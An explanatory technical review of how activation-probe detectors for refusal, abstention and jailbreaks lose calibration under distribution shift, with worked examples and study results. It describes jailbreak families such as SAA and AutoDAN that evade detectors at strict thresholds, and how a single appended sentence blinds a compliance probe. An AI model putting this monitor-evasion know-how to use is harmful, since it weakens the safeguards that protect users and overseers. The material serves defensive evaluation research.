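# Calibration of activation-based abstention and refusal signals under distribution shift

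## What are these signals, and what does it mean for one to be calibrated?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which hold information about the prompt that may not appear in the answer. Researchers train small classifiers on these activations to predict, for instance, that a request is harmful, that the model's answer will be wrong, or that a question leaves out something the answer depends on. Developers then program the system to respond to the prediction by refusing, saying that it does not know, or asking the user for more information.

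The method needs little extra computation, because the model already computes the activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) puts the running cost of its best classifier at less than a ten-thousandth of a language model's for the same job, and Google now uses such classifiers in its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. But developers set every such classifier's parameters and cut-off using one collection of prompts, then apply it to others, which may differ in subject, language, length or the users' intentions. Such a difference is called a distribution shift. Loosely speaking, a classifier is calibrated if its scores mean what its designers take them to mean. A shift can make a score lose one kind of meaning but not another.

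### From a prompt to a decision

Suppose a user types "How do I open a lock without its key?" The model splits the sentence into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers, a few dozen in a mid-sized model. At each layer, it computes a vector of several thousand numbers for each token, called the activation, or hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and returns a single number, the score.

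A designer first has to choose which activation to use. Many probes use the one at the last token of the prompt, since by then the model has processed the whole prompt, while others average over all the tokens. Researchers usually try several layers and keep the one that works best on held-out examples.

The commonest probe is logistic regression. With x for the activation, it computes

s = w·x + b  and  p = σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

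where w is a vector of weights as long as x, and b is a single number. The function σ squeezes any score into the range from 0 to 1, so that p looks like a probability. Training picks the w and b that minimise cross-entropy, a penalty of −log p on each positive example and −log(1 − p) on each negative one. Most designers add a penalty on large weights, because a probe often has more weights than its training set has examples: Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, fitted theirs on 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts.

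Another common probe involves no optimisation at all. It takes the mean activation of the positive examples, μ₁, and the mean of the negative ones, μ₀, and uses the line between them:

d = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖  and  s = d·x

The vector d is a direction in activation space, and the score is the projection of x onto it. The best-known example is the refusal direction, which separates requests that a model refuses from requests that it answers. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, built a direction from ten labelled pairs of texts. They note that with a threshold halfway between the two projected means, the rule assigns each text to the nearer mean. The projection has no natural scale. It depends on both the length of x and the angle between x and d, and it can fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

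With either probe, the system acts if the score exceeds a threshold τ. If τ is 1.645, the model answers the lock question at a score of 1.2, but the system would refuse at 1.7.

A learned head retrains part of the network for the new task, whereas a probe reads the existing activations. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues branched off from one of Anthropic's Claude models just before its final layer and retrained that layer to complete a fixed suffix with "harmful" or "not". The retrained layer performed about as well as a separate classifier that uses a quarter of the main model's compute. The better linear probes performed between separate classifiers that use 2% and 9% of the main model's compute.

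That extra freedom can make a head overfit its training data. *You Only Pass Once* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a fixed direction and extra weights trained inside the model could judge whether a passage contains the answer to a question. On the dataset used for fitting, the trained weights were correct 91% of the time and the direction 82.5%. On other datasets, the trained weights fell to 69% and the direction to 80%. The comparison somewhat favored the direction, which got a new threshold on each new dataset while the trained weights got no adjustment. Cunningham and colleagues saw something closer to the reverse, with their retrained layer doing better on unfamiliar attacks than its loss on familiar data had suggested.

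### Three decisions and the labels behind them

The user gets no answer whether a model refuses, abstains or asks a clarifying question, but the probes for these behaviors are trained on different labels.

For refusal, the label describes the request. Cunningham and colleagues used about 70,000 prompts that other models had written, with a list of permitted and restricted content as the guide. Half of the prompts were attempts to get instructions for biological weapons.

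Abstention probes can be trained on two kinds of label. The first is correctness. Researchers grade the model's answers to many questions and train the probe to tell right answers from wrong ones. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with logistic regression on the activation at the last token of the answer, so its probe works only after the model has written an answer. The second is answerability, which is a property of the question. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes questions that omit a necessary quantity, questions whose accompanying passage lacks the fact, and questions to which nobody knows the answer. The model should abstain on all three types, but one probe may not detect them all.

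A probe that detects when a model should ask for clarification is trained on questions that need clarification and questions that do not. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) used pairs of one ambiguous and one clear question. In a conversation, the label has to change from turn to turn, so Kamiński and colleagues revealed the details of a task one message at a time and labeled each point in the conversation as underspecified until all the necessary details had appeared.

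In all three decisions, what a model will do is a different target from what it should do. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, sorted requests by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them, so harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused formed separate groups. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations clustered by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the whole prompt, after the formatting marks that close the user's turn, they clustered by whether the model was about to refuse. A probe at the later position can therefore predict behaviour very well and still be a poor safeguard. When a jailbreak gets round the model's safety training, the model accepts a harmful request, and a probe for behaviour would correctly predict acceptance.

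The gap is wider for clarifying questions. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. Most models recognised 60% or more of the ambiguous questions when asked whether a question was ambiguous, but when they were just given the question, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. A probe trained to predict whether a model would ask would have had almost no positive examples.

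Correctness probes are a mixed case because they predict the model's errors, which are both something the model does and the reason it should abstain. Since the labels depend on the model's behavior, they go out of date when the model changes.

### Ranking, probabilities and thresholds

At a given threshold, a probe's false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of cases needing no action that it flags, and its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of cases needing action that it flags.

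AUROC, the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR, measures only ranking, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. It equals the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. It also averages over every possible threshold, including many that nobody would use. If 5% of harmless prompts score above every attack and the other 95% score below them all, the AUROC is 0.95, but a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts catches no attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues found real attack families with a high AUROC and a low TPR at a strict threshold. For the same reason, Cunningham and colleagues computed the area only for FPRs between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale.

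Probability calibration is a stricter requirement. A probe meets it if, among all the cases to which it assigns probability p, a fraction p are positive. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups cases by predicted probability, takes the gap in each group between the mean prediction and the observed frequency of positives, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. A probe that assigns every case the overall frequency of positives has an ECE of 0, even though it cannot distinguish positives from negatives. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) raises the subtler problem that the same predicted probability can be too high for one type of input and too low for another. These errors cancel when the types are averaged together. The Brier score, the mean of (p − y)² where y is 1 for positives and 0 for negatives, penalises poor ranking as well as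 poor probabilities.

Platt scaling repairs probabilities after training. It fits a scale a and a shift c on a calibration set of labelled examples, and replaces the raw output with

p = σ(a·s + c)

Temperature scaling fits only the scale a. For the two-class case, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes it as Platt scaling with the shift set to zero. Neither method changes the ranking as long as a is positive.

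Raw probe scores often need recalibration. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained logistic probes to recognise correct medical statements. The mean AUROC was a usable 0.775 on text in the training style, but the raw ECE, averaged over four models and four writing styles, was 0.341. Platt scaling reduced it to 0.135, still well above the 0.05 that many researchers take as the limit for good calibration. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), Platt scaling cut the ECE of a linear probe from 0.141 to 0.072 and that of a small neural network from 0.125 to 0.039. Before scaling, the network had the better ECE but the linear probe had the better Brier score (0.198 against 0.202), so which one looked better depended on the metric. *Future Confidence Distillation in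 Large Language Models* (2026) found that logistic regression had a clearly better ECE than a neural network when there were only 600 training examples per domain.

The third property is threshold transfer. Tehabsim and colleagues set their threshold from harmless prompts alone. They choose a budget α, say 5%, and place τ so that a share α of the harmless prompts in the calibration set score above it. The realised FPR is the share of new harmless prompts that score above the same τ, and the threshold transfers if that share stays close to α. Some scatter is unavoidable. With 200 calibration prompts and a 5% budget, τ rests on the ten highest scores, and chance alone typically moves the realised rate by about one and a half percentage points. (Some statistical methods attach a guarantee to this step, under conditions of their own.)

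A probe whose probabilities stay perfectly accurate will still flag more harmless prompts at the same threshold if the new traffic contains more borderline ones. Inaccurate probabilities can also make a threshold unreliable. Kamiński and colleagues act whenever the Platt-scaled probability exceeds 0.5, so their threshold is only as reliable as those probabilities.

Researchers often describe the effect of an abstention threshold by coverage, the share of questions the model answers, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. Zhang and colleagues compare a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of them right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first makes far fewer errors, but the second might do just as well if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about, so a fair comparison holds coverage equal.

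### Three kinds of shift

Here x is the prompt and y is its correct label. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) surveys machine learning's standard vocabulary for changes in the joint distribution of x and y.

In covariate shift, the mix of prompts P(x) changes, while P(y | x), the probability of a label given the prompt, stays the same. Tehabsim and colleagues studied a case of this by applying thresholds from a collection of curated instructions to prompts typed by real users. It is covariate shift because a given prompt is as harmless in one collection as in the other.

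Prior shift, or label shift, is a change in P(y), the frequency of each label, while the distribution of prompts within each class stays the same. For example, Cunningham and colleagues used a training set in which half the prompts were harmful, but they assume that harmful prompts make up a negligible part of real traffic.

Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), which means the same input can have a different label. For example, the written rules behind those training prompts restrict teaching the model new ciphers, but a developer without that rule would label a prompt that does this harmless. Retraining the model can cause concept shift for a correctness probe, because the model may now correctly answer a question it used to get wrong.

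*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that the original P(y | x) is undefined for inputs that never occur in the original data. Under this scheme, then, we cannot tell from the data whether the concept has shifted for a wholly new type of attack.

Probes add a further complication because they reduce the whole prompt to one score. The probability of harm at a given score is the average of P(y | x) over all prompts with that score. Covariate shift doesn't change P(y | x) for any prompt, but it changes which prompts share the score, so the average can change. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) includes a derivation of this result. If harmless prompts start to score higher because of their style or length, a score that used to mark borderline cases will mark mostly harmless ones, even though no label has changed.

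### A worked example

Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of harmful prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. A threshold of 1.645 then flags 5% of harmless prompts and about 91% of harmful ones. The AUROC is Φ(3/√2) = 0.983, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If half of all prompts are harmful, Bayes' rule gives the probability of harm at score s as σ(3s − 4.5), the logistic form that Platt scaling fits. This probability is 50% at a score of 1.5.

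Now suppose the users' style changes so that every score rises by 0.5. The distance between the two groups stays the same, so the AUROC remains 0.983 and monitoring it alone would not reveal a problem. But the old threshold now flags about 12.6% of harmless prompts, two and a half times the budget. The correct probability is now σ(3s − 6), so a score of 1.5 means about 18%. The ECE of the old formula rises only to about 0.08, even though the FPR has more than doubled. Raising τ to 2.145 brings the FPR back within budget. Temperature scaling can't correct the probabilities, because it only rescales the logits and the error is a constant shift.

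When Sadhu and colleagues tested their direction on eleven held-out distributions, its mean AUROC was 0.728, and a threshold carried over from other domains gave FPRs between 77% and 94%. The threshold does not fully explain these high rates, because with normally distributed scores and an AUROC of 0.728, even a threshold set to catch exactly 95% of violations would flag about 78% of compliant cases.

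Prior shift instead changes the fraction of alarms that are correct. It doesn't change the AUROC, FPR or TPR, because none of them depends on how common each class is. Suppose the FPR is 5%, the TPR is 90% after rounding, and one prompt in 1,000 is harmful. Among 100,000 prompts, the probe flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only 90 of its 5,085 alarms, or under 2%, are correct.

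| | Original, half harmful | All scores up by 0.5 | One in 1,000 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| FPR at threshold 1.645 | 5% | 12.6% | 5% |
| TPR at threshold 1.645 | 91% | 97% | 91% |
| Probability of harm at score 1.5 | 50% | 18% | 0.1% |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 95% | 88% | 1.8% |

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) treats label shift as a multiplication of the odds. Going from equal classes to one harmful prompt in 1,000 divides the odds of harm at every score by 999. A prompt is then more likely than not to be harmful only if it scores above 3.8, and about four in five harmful prompts don't. Methods that rely on balanced classes also fail. Luo and colleagues could set their threshold at the median score of a new dataset because exactly half of its questions were unanswerable. On traffic with one harmful prompt in 1,000, a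 median threshold would flag half of all prompts.

Production systems therefore need FPRs far below 5%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a system that combines linear probes with larger classifiers and refuses 0.05% of production traffic. If the probe in the example had an FPR of 0.05% and still caught 90% of harmful prompts, it would raise about 50 false alarms and 90 correct ones. But with the two groups three standard deviations apart, a threshold that strict would catch only 39% of harmful prompts. To catch 90%, the groups would have to be about 4.6 standard deviations apart.

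## Does a threshold keep its false-alarm rate when the prompts change?

A threshold often does not keep its false-alarm rate when the prompts change, and the error can be large. Tehabsim and colleagues used a curated collection of instructions to set jailbreak detectors so that they flagged 5% of harmless prompts. On one collection of harmless prompts from real users, the detectors flagged between 3% and 30%, and most flagged more than 10%. Sadhu and colleagues applied thresholds set in one area of regulation to another. The typical threshold stayed close to its target, but the worst flagged five or six times as many cases as intended. Setting a new threshold on the new prompts restores the false-alarm rate but can let through many attacks that the old threshold caught.

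### From curated instructions to real users

Tehabsim and colleagues compared four detectors that use a model's internal computations. One was the linear probe described above, a logistic regression. MTK (manifold trajectory kinetics) compares a prompt's activations at each layer with those of 1,600 stored reference prompts, half of them harmless and half malicious. GradSafe computes the prompt's gradients, which measure how training on it would change the model's weights, and compares them with those of known safe and unsafe prompts. HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the activations. The baseline was windowed perplexity, which measures only how improbable the wording is in each stretch of the prompt.

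They ran all five on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, small open chat models from 2023 and 2024. For each combination, they set a 5% threshold on 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and applied it to 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat and 500 from WildChat, two collections of messages people sent to chatbots. They also measured detection on twelve families of published jailbreaks. The table gives their results for the linear probe, with detection averaged over the twelve families.

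| Linear probe | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR on ToxicChat, 5% threshold from Dolly | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| FPR on WildChat, 5% threshold from Dolly | 23.2% | 17.4% | 25.6% | 15.2% |
| Attacks detected, 5% threshold from Dolly | 95.4% | 88.0% | 76.5% | 76.5% |
| Attacks detected, 5% threshold from ToxicChat | 70.5% | 68.3% | 50.6% | 40.3% |
| Attacks detected, 1% threshold from ToxicChat | 36.3% | 41.6% | 28.6% | 18.8% |

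The linear probe raised two and a half to five times as many false alarms as intended. MTK did about the same, with a false-positive rate on ToxicChat of 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the model. GradSafe's rate ranged from 7.8% on Llama-2 to 30.4% on Mistral. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded 5%.

Chance explains some of this, because 200 prompts give only a rough estimate of where the top 5% begins. If Dolly and ToxicChat prompts came from the same distribution, the FPR would stay below about 9% in 95% of cases. On ToxicChat, 16 of the 20 combinations exceeded 9%, and most still exceeded the limit after it was raised to account for the number of comparisons.

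The small calibration set does not explain the gap either. Tehabsim and colleagues reset MTK's threshold using ToxicChat samples of the same size as the Dolly set, and the FPR was lower than with the Dolly threshold. They also removed the WildChat prompts with obvious jailbreak phrases, in case a few suspicious messages had caused the false alarms, and the results hardly changed.

Familiarity with Dolly may be part of the explanation. MTK and the linear probe use the same 800 harmless prompts, MTK as references and the probe as training examples, and 300 of them come from Dolly. Both detectors give Dolly prompts lower scores than real users' prompts, and low scores on the calibration set produce a low threshold. But familiarity can't fully explain the false alarms, because windowed perplexity has no reference prompts and still flagged 12% to 17% of ToxicChat.

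Some thresholds did hold up. Thresholds set on ToxicChat and applied to WildChat, or the reverse, worked better than Dolly thresholds did on either, although neither transfer was exact. This suggests that the calibration prompts need to resemble real traffic but need not come from the same service. HiddenDetect's FPR on ToxicChat also stayed fairly close to its target, at 2.6% to 9.8%, but with the Dolly threshold it caught only 13% of attacks on Llama-3 and 4% on Mistral. GradSafe on Llama-2 is a better example of a threshold that held up, with an FPR of 7.8% and 77.5% of attacks detected.

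### What a realistic threshold costs

When Tehabsim and colleagues set the thresholds on ToxicChat instead, the FPR on other ToxicChat prompts returned to roughly 5%, but detection rates fell. The linear probe's rate dropped by between 20 and 36 percentage points, and MTK's rate on Llama-2 dropped from 96.5% to 57.0%. The high detection rates under the Dolly threshold had therefore depended partly on an FPR above the intended level.

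Some attacks produce much larger failures than the average. One of the twelve families, SAA (simple adaptive attacks), wraps the harmful request in a template and adds a string of characters chosen to make the model comply. On Llama-3, MTK ranked SAA prompts above harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.918, yet its 5% threshold caught 0.2% of the SAA prompts. If the scores followed the two bell curves in the earlier worked example, the same AUROC would correspond to about 63% detection.

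The two figures are compatible because SAA prompts can all score in a narrow band above most harmless prompts but below the threshold. On Llama-2, MTK's detection of SAA rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

The original SAA prompts all contain the same underlying request, which alone could have caused the clustering. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built 850 new prompts, each with a different harmful request. MTK still detected only 11.2% of them on Llama-2, 0.7% on Llama-3 and 1.8% on Vicuna. When they removed only the added characters, detection rose to 93.5% on Llama-2 and 96.9% on Llama-3, but only to 6.7% on Vicuna.

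Other families had similar gaps. MTK on Llama-2 had an AUROC of 0.902 for requests translated into Zulu but caught only 3.4% of them. On Mistral, it did well on SAA but caught only 10.8% of prompts from AutoDAN, a method that evolves jailbreak templates, despite an AUROC of 0.925 on them. Of the 16 combinations of four internal detectors and four models, 11 had at least one sizeable family with an AUROC of 0.85 or more and detection below 20%. Leaving out SAA reduced the count only to nine.

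Sometimes the detector can't reliably score attack prompts above benign ones. The linear probe on Llama-3 had an AUROC of 0.586 for SAA, so no choice of threshold would have helped much. On Vicuna, the same kind of probe had an AUROC of 0.885 but still caught none of the SAA prompts at a 5% FPR. A somewhat looser threshold might let the Vicuna probe catch some of them, whereas Llama-3 needs a probe trained on different data or another kind of detector.

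A 5% FPR is too high for most products. With a 1% target, none of the internal detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. MTK on Llama-3, which had the best mean AUROC (0.962), caught 17.4%. Windowed perplexity caught at most 17.1% overall, but it caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models because the added characters make the text so improbable. A system that combined the two kinds of detector could catch attacks that one of them misses, as long as their combined false alarms stayed within the target.

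These results apply to attackers who don't know about the detector and send jailbreaks published by others. An attacker who adjusted the prompts to lower the detector's score would presumably get more of them past it. The detection rates also count attack prompts, many of which would not have produced anything dangerous. Tehabsim and colleagues manually checked 40 model outputs that an automatic judge had labelled harmful and found that only three gave information someone could use to cause harm.

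### How the reference prompts affect detection

A threshold depends on the calibration prompts, but the scores themselves depend on the examples from which the designer built the detector. MTK makes this dependence easy to trace. At each layer, it finds the k harmless reference prompts whose activations lie nearest to those of the new prompt. For the j-th nearest, it counts m_j, the number of malicious references that lie nearer still. That harmless reference then has rank j + m_j among all the references, and the average rank over the k of them is

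r = (k + 1)/2 + (1/k) · (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_k)

An outlier-detection algorithm then checks whether the sequence of averages across layers looks unusual for a harmless prompt. Adding or removing references can change every m_j, even if the prompt and the model stay the same.

Tehabsim and colleagues drew the 1,600 references afresh many times while keeping the test prompts fixed. On Mistral, detection of SAA ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the draw. Over 50 runs of the full released procedure, the mean AUROC varied relatively little. The random seeds in MTK's published configuration gave the best mean AUROC of the 50 runs on three models and the second best on the fourth, so results from those seeds alone make the method look better than it typically is. (The variation between draws was not always larger than the uncertainty from having a limited number of test prompts.)

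To test whether particular references cause particular gaps, they replaced 200 of the 800 malicious references with SAA-style prompts. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts. They set a new 5% threshold after every change, and the table gives averages over three sets of references.

| Attacks detected by MTK | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
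| SAA, original references | 4.0% | 0.2% | 43.8% | 1.1% |
| SAA, ordinary replacements | 0.0% | 0.2% | 35.7% | 0.9% |
| SAA, SAA-style replacements | 70.6% | 100% | 32.4% | 100% |
| Other eleven families, original references | 61.0% | 78.5% | 47.2% | 56.3% |
| Other eleven families, ordinary replacements | 55.5% | 78.9% | 41.7% | 55.9% |
| Other eleven families, SAA-style replacements | 56.4% | 72.7% | 9.5% | 49.2% |

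On three models, the new references solved most or all of the SAA problem, but Llama-3 and Vicuna lost six or seven points on the other attacks. Llama-2 also lost a few points, but it lost as many with the ordinary replacements, so the SAA-style prompts were probably not the cause. On Mistral, however, detection of SAA fell slightly and detection of the other attacks fell by four-fifths.

One likely reason for such trade-offs is that all families share one threshold. If the new references raise the scores of some harmless prompts, the threshold has to rise to keep the FPR at 5%, and attacks that used to score just above it now fall below. Whatever the cause, a team that patches a detector against one new attack needs to set the threshold again and re-test the attacks it already caught.

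Small flaws in the reference data can also distort results. Tehabsim and colleagues found three badly formatted entries among the malicious references for Llama-2, and these often lay close to SAA prompts. MTK's AUROC for SAA tended to rise with the number of these entries in a draw (rank correlation of 0.83 over 50 draws). The entries contributed little to the poor detection at the 5% threshold, but they inflated the AUROC for a reason unrelated to harm.

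### Moving a threshold between areas of regulation

Sadhu and colleagues studied a different task, detecting whether a described case breaks a written rule. Their Internal Compliance Score, described earlier, is the projection onto a direction built from ten labelled pairs. The cases came from 20 domains, including health privacy, cryptocurrency regulation and the content policies of Reddit and GitHub. They ran the threshold tests on Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model.

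A direction and a threshold were fitted in each domain and applied to every other domain, giving 380 combinations. The directions transferred very well. Their mean AUROC was 0.952 in the domain where they were fitted and 0.943 elsewhere, and no combination fell below 0.79. The thresholds, set for a 5% false-positive rate (FPR), transferred less well. The median FPR in a new domain was 7%, which many users would accept, but in the worst 5% of combinations the FPR was at least 26–31%.

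Thresholds meant to catch 95% of violations were even less reliable. They flagged 27.7% of compliant cases in their own domain and 34.7% on average in others. The FPRs of 77–94% mentioned earlier come from the worst 5% of these combinations, so they aren't typical of a move from one regulation to another. In some new domains, the thresholds instead caught too few violations, as few as 25%.

The probabilities also became less well calibrated. After Platt scaling, the ECE was excellent within a domain, at 0.023, but 0.156 across domains. In the worst 5% of combinations, it was at least 0.40. Mean accuracy fell only from 90.3% to 88.0%, so it was a poor indicator of these problems.

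The Internal Compliance Score also flagged 18% of ordinary instructions from Dolly and a similar collection, which have nothing to do with regulation. False-alarm rates were higher on harmless requests that sound dangerous. The score flagged 44% of them, and *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) found that a threshold set to flag 5% of other harmless prompts flagged 27–31% of the dangerous-sounding ones.

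Separate safety classifiers had the opposite problem and raised too few alarms. Sadhu and colleagues tested several guard models, which are language models trained to label harmful text. At the thresholds their developers had chosen, most caught no more than about a fifth of regulatory violations. Ten labelled pairs were enough to find much better thresholds. WildGuard's F1 score, which combines the share of violations caught with the share of alarms that are correct, rose from 0.12 to 0.69. Its scores already contained useful information about violations, but a threshold meant for harmful content was far too high for breaches of data-protection law.

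### What the compliance score responds to

Sadhu and colleagues tested whether a detector of rule violations depends on the rule, as it should. When they deleted the rule from every case and refitted the detector's direction, its AUROC went from 0.952 to 0.955. Substituting a rule from an unrelated domain also gave 0.955. When they kept the rule but deleted the description of the case, the AUROC dropped to 0.563. Deleting the rule also made little difference on four larger models.

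Perhaps the detector did not use the rule because, in most of these cases, the description alone suggests whether somebody did something wrong. A classifier that only counts words reached 0.896, and a direction fitted to positive and negative film reviews reached 0.914.

To rule this out, Sadhu and colleagues wrote 800 cases in which the answer cannot be inferred from the rule or the description alone. In one example, a bank may run simplified checks on a dormant retail account below $1,000 or a dormant institutional account below $5,000. Running them on a retail account with $2,500 breaks the rule, while running them on an institutional account with the same balance complies. A second version of the rule swaps the two limits, which reverses both verdicts.

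On these cases the Internal Compliance Score had an AUROC of 0.501, no better than guessing. A guard model that takes the rule as part of its input reached only 0.535. A language model that reasoned step by step before answering reached 0.849 on a sample of 160 cases, so the task is solvable. Probes that Sadhu and colleagues trained directly on the new cases did a little better than guessing, reaching at most 0.670.

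The score therefore seems to measure how much a text sounds like a description of wrongdoing. This would help explain why the direction transfers but the threshold doesn't. Violations sound worse than compliant cases in nearly every domain, so the same direction separates them. But a compliant case about money laundering may sound worse than one about online education, and a single cut-off can't account for that difference between domains.

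The score is also sensitive to the end of the text, because it uses the activation at the last token. Adding one sentence in the style of a compliant organisation to the end of a case made the detector miss 72% of the violations it had previously caught. A misleading sentence at the beginning had almost no effect. When Sadhu and colleagues put the rule after the description instead of before it, the AUROC fell to 0.668. A template change that no user would notice could therefore make both the ranking and the threshold less reliable.

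### Why the ranking can survive when the threshold fails

Suppose that a change of subject or style adds the same vector δ to every activation. For a linear probe, each score becomes

s′ = w·(x + δ) + b = s + w·δ

so every score moves by the same amount, w·δ. As in the earlier worked example, the FPR changes but the AUROC does not. With normally distributed scores, the linear probe's FPRs of 12.4% to 25.6% on real users' prompts would require a shift of only about half to one standard deviation. A wider spread of scores can do similar damage with no change in the mean. If the standard deviation grew by half, a 5% threshold would flag about 14% of harmless prompts.

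Thresholds are also fragile because they depend on the few highest scores in the calibration set. Real users send fragments, pasted documents and crude jokes, which are rare in curated instructions. If a modest number of these score high, the FPR can double while the AUROC hardly changes, because the AUROC averages over all the harmless prompts.

How many detections are lost by moving the threshold depends on whether the harmful prompts shift too. In the regulatory tests, compliant and violating cases both came from the new domain. If both groups of scores rise together, a higher threshold restores the FPR and still catches as many violations. In the jailbreak tests, the attacks stayed the same and only the harmless prompts changed. Real users' prompts scored closer to the attacks than Dolly prompts did, so the two groups overlapped more and the scores ranked attacks above harmless prompts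 less reliably. As a result, the linear probe on Llama-2 caught 95.4% of attacks at a 5% FPR on Dolly but only 70.5% at a similar FPR on ToxicChat, and no threshold could have recovered the difference without more false alarms.

Detectors that read only text fail in the same two ways, so the failures don't come from using activations. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. It set each detector's threshold for a 1% FPR on one source of prompts and applied it to others. A language model acting as judge still separated attacks from harmless text, and only its threshold was wrong. One of the smaller classifiers scored harmless documents so high that even a new threshold set for a 1% FPR missed more than 98% of the attacks hidden in documents. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), another test of prompt-injection detectors,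 one classifier missed most attacks in computer code at a low FPR, and another still caught attacks in code but raised many false alarms on legal text.

The clearest measurements of both failures in probes come from models that take images as well as text. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to detect unsafe combinations of a photograph and a request, then moved them between two benchmarks. A threshold set for a 5% FPR gave FPRs of 1.7% to 13.6% in one direction and 55% to 79.5% in the other, so a successful transfer from A to B is no evidence that B to A will work. New thresholds brought the FPR back to between 4.2% and 5.1% in every case, but the study set and checked them on the same harmless examples.

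Even after the correction, the probes were almost useless on the new benchmark. Their AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.67, and they caught only 6% to 14% of the unsafe requests. Probes trained on the new benchmark caught 34% to 89%, though photographs that appear in both the training and test data inflate the top of that range. A team with only harmless examples of its new traffic would have seen the FPR return to 5% but could not have known that the probe now missed at least 85% of unsafe requests.

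## Why do refusal probes that look perfect fail on new kinds of request?

A probe for harmful requests can classify more than 98% of familiar prompts correctly and still miss nearly every harmful prompt in a new dataset. The usual explanation is that the probe has learned shortcuts, which are features such as wording, format or topic that happened to distinguish harmful training examples from harmless ones, instead of harm itself. The evidence mostly supports this explanation and suggests that the training data is the main cause. The activations generally contain enough information to do better, but a probe can get near-perfect scores on common training sets without using it.

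### How a probe can succeed without detecting harm

Probe designers often take harmful examples from one dataset and harmless examples from another, and the datasets differ in more than harmfulness. A common pairing is AdvBench, a list of harmful instructions, with Alpaca, a set of everyday ones. Llorente-Saguer (2026) noticed in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* that all AdvBench prompts end in a full stop, while almost no Alpaca prompts do. A classifier that used only the final punctuation mark separated the two datasets with an AUROC above 0.99.

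Some shortcuts are harder to spot. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that the item numbers in some of their prompts correlated with the labels, and that the same requests appeared in both the training and test data. They had to run a separate study with corrected numbering and no shared requests.

The number of dimensions makes the problem worse. With 200 training examples and 4,096-dimensional activations, some direction will almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. Testing on held-out prompts exposes patterns that arose by chance, but not a probe's reliance on the full stop, which is just as predictive in held-out AdvBench prompts. We also can't tell from good results which feature a probe uses. Llorente-Saguer fitted one direction to the last token's activation and another to the highest value of each coordinate across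 the tokens. The two directions were about 73° apart, yet both separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC above 0.9.

*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three safety benchmarks for small classifiers trained on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, and concludes that the activations already contain safety information in linearly separable form. That may be true, but classifiers that relied on shortcuts could have achieved the same scores.

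### Separating wording from harm

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested the shortcut explanation on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Their probe was a support vector machine, a classifier that fits the widest-margin boundary between two groups. Its input was the last layer's activation at the last token. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. On held-out prompts from the same datasets, the probe's accuracy was between 98.8% and 100%.

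They then tested the probes on three new datasets, the harmless Dolly and the harmful HarmBench and AdvBench. They describe the loss of accuracy as 15 to 99 percentage points, but it was only 4 to 21 points on Dolly, compared with 56 to 99 on the harmful datasets. One probe for Llama-3.1-70B detected just 0.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 0.4% of those in AdvBench.

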